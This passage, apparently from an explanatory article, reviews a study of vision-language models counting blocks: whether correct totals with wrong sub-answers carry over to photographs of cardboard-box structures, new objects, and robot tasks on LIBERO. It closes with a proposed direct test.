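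Confidence was a better guide for some of these models. The researchers recorded the probability each model gave to the correct option under normal conditions, then suppressed its written reasoning and asked again. They compared each question the model got right the second time with each one it got wrong. For SpaceR, one of the open models, the question it got right had the higher original probability in about 96% of comparisons. For Vision-R1, the figure was 57%, close to chance. This measure requires the answer key, so users can't check new questions this way.

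Rim and colleagues tested their smaller models on photographs of 50 cardboard-box structures that they had built by hand:

| | Benchmark pictures | Photographs | Photographs right, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 4.3% | 4.0% | 2 |
| Totals only | 39.7% | 24.0% | 12 |
| Written solutions | 40.8% | 28.0% | 14 |
| With reinforcement learning | 50.7% | 38.0% | 19 |

The rise from 4.0% to 38.0% shows that training on computer-generated pictures carried over to real ones, but it is weak evidence about mismatches. The totals-only model is the better comparison, because all its correct totals on the benchmark were unsupported. It got 12 of the 50 photographs right, only two fewer than the model trained on written solutions. If unsupported answers were useless outside the training data, it should have done about as badly as the untrained model. The model trained with reinforcement learning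 got seven more right than the totals-only model, but with 50 photographs that gap could be chance, and the reinforcement learning model had also been more accurate on the benchmark.

The larger model with reinforcement learning trained only on cubes, where it got 66% of the totals right, but it also scored 56–60% on factory boxes and two kinds of food can. Its counting carried over to new objects, though these scores don't show whether its sub-answers were the reason.

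The same paper reports block-counting scores for five models that control robots. Models with higher scores tended to have higher published success rates on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks. The rank correlation was 0.80, but with only five models it wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.13). All five got between 1.5% and 4.2% of the totals right, so the ranking depends on very small differences. The comparison also used only the totals, so even a statistically significant correlation would not show that failed sub-tasks predict failure on robot tasks.

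Neither the photographs nor the robot tasks isolate the effect, so the evidence that mismatches predict later failure in multimodal models is thin. A direct test would start with pictures on which a model got the total right, some with correct sub-answers and some without. The tester would add or remove one block in each picture and ask for the total again. If the model used a fragile method on the pictures without correct sub-answers, it should get the new total wrong more often on those than on the others, when the structures are of the same size and difficulty.
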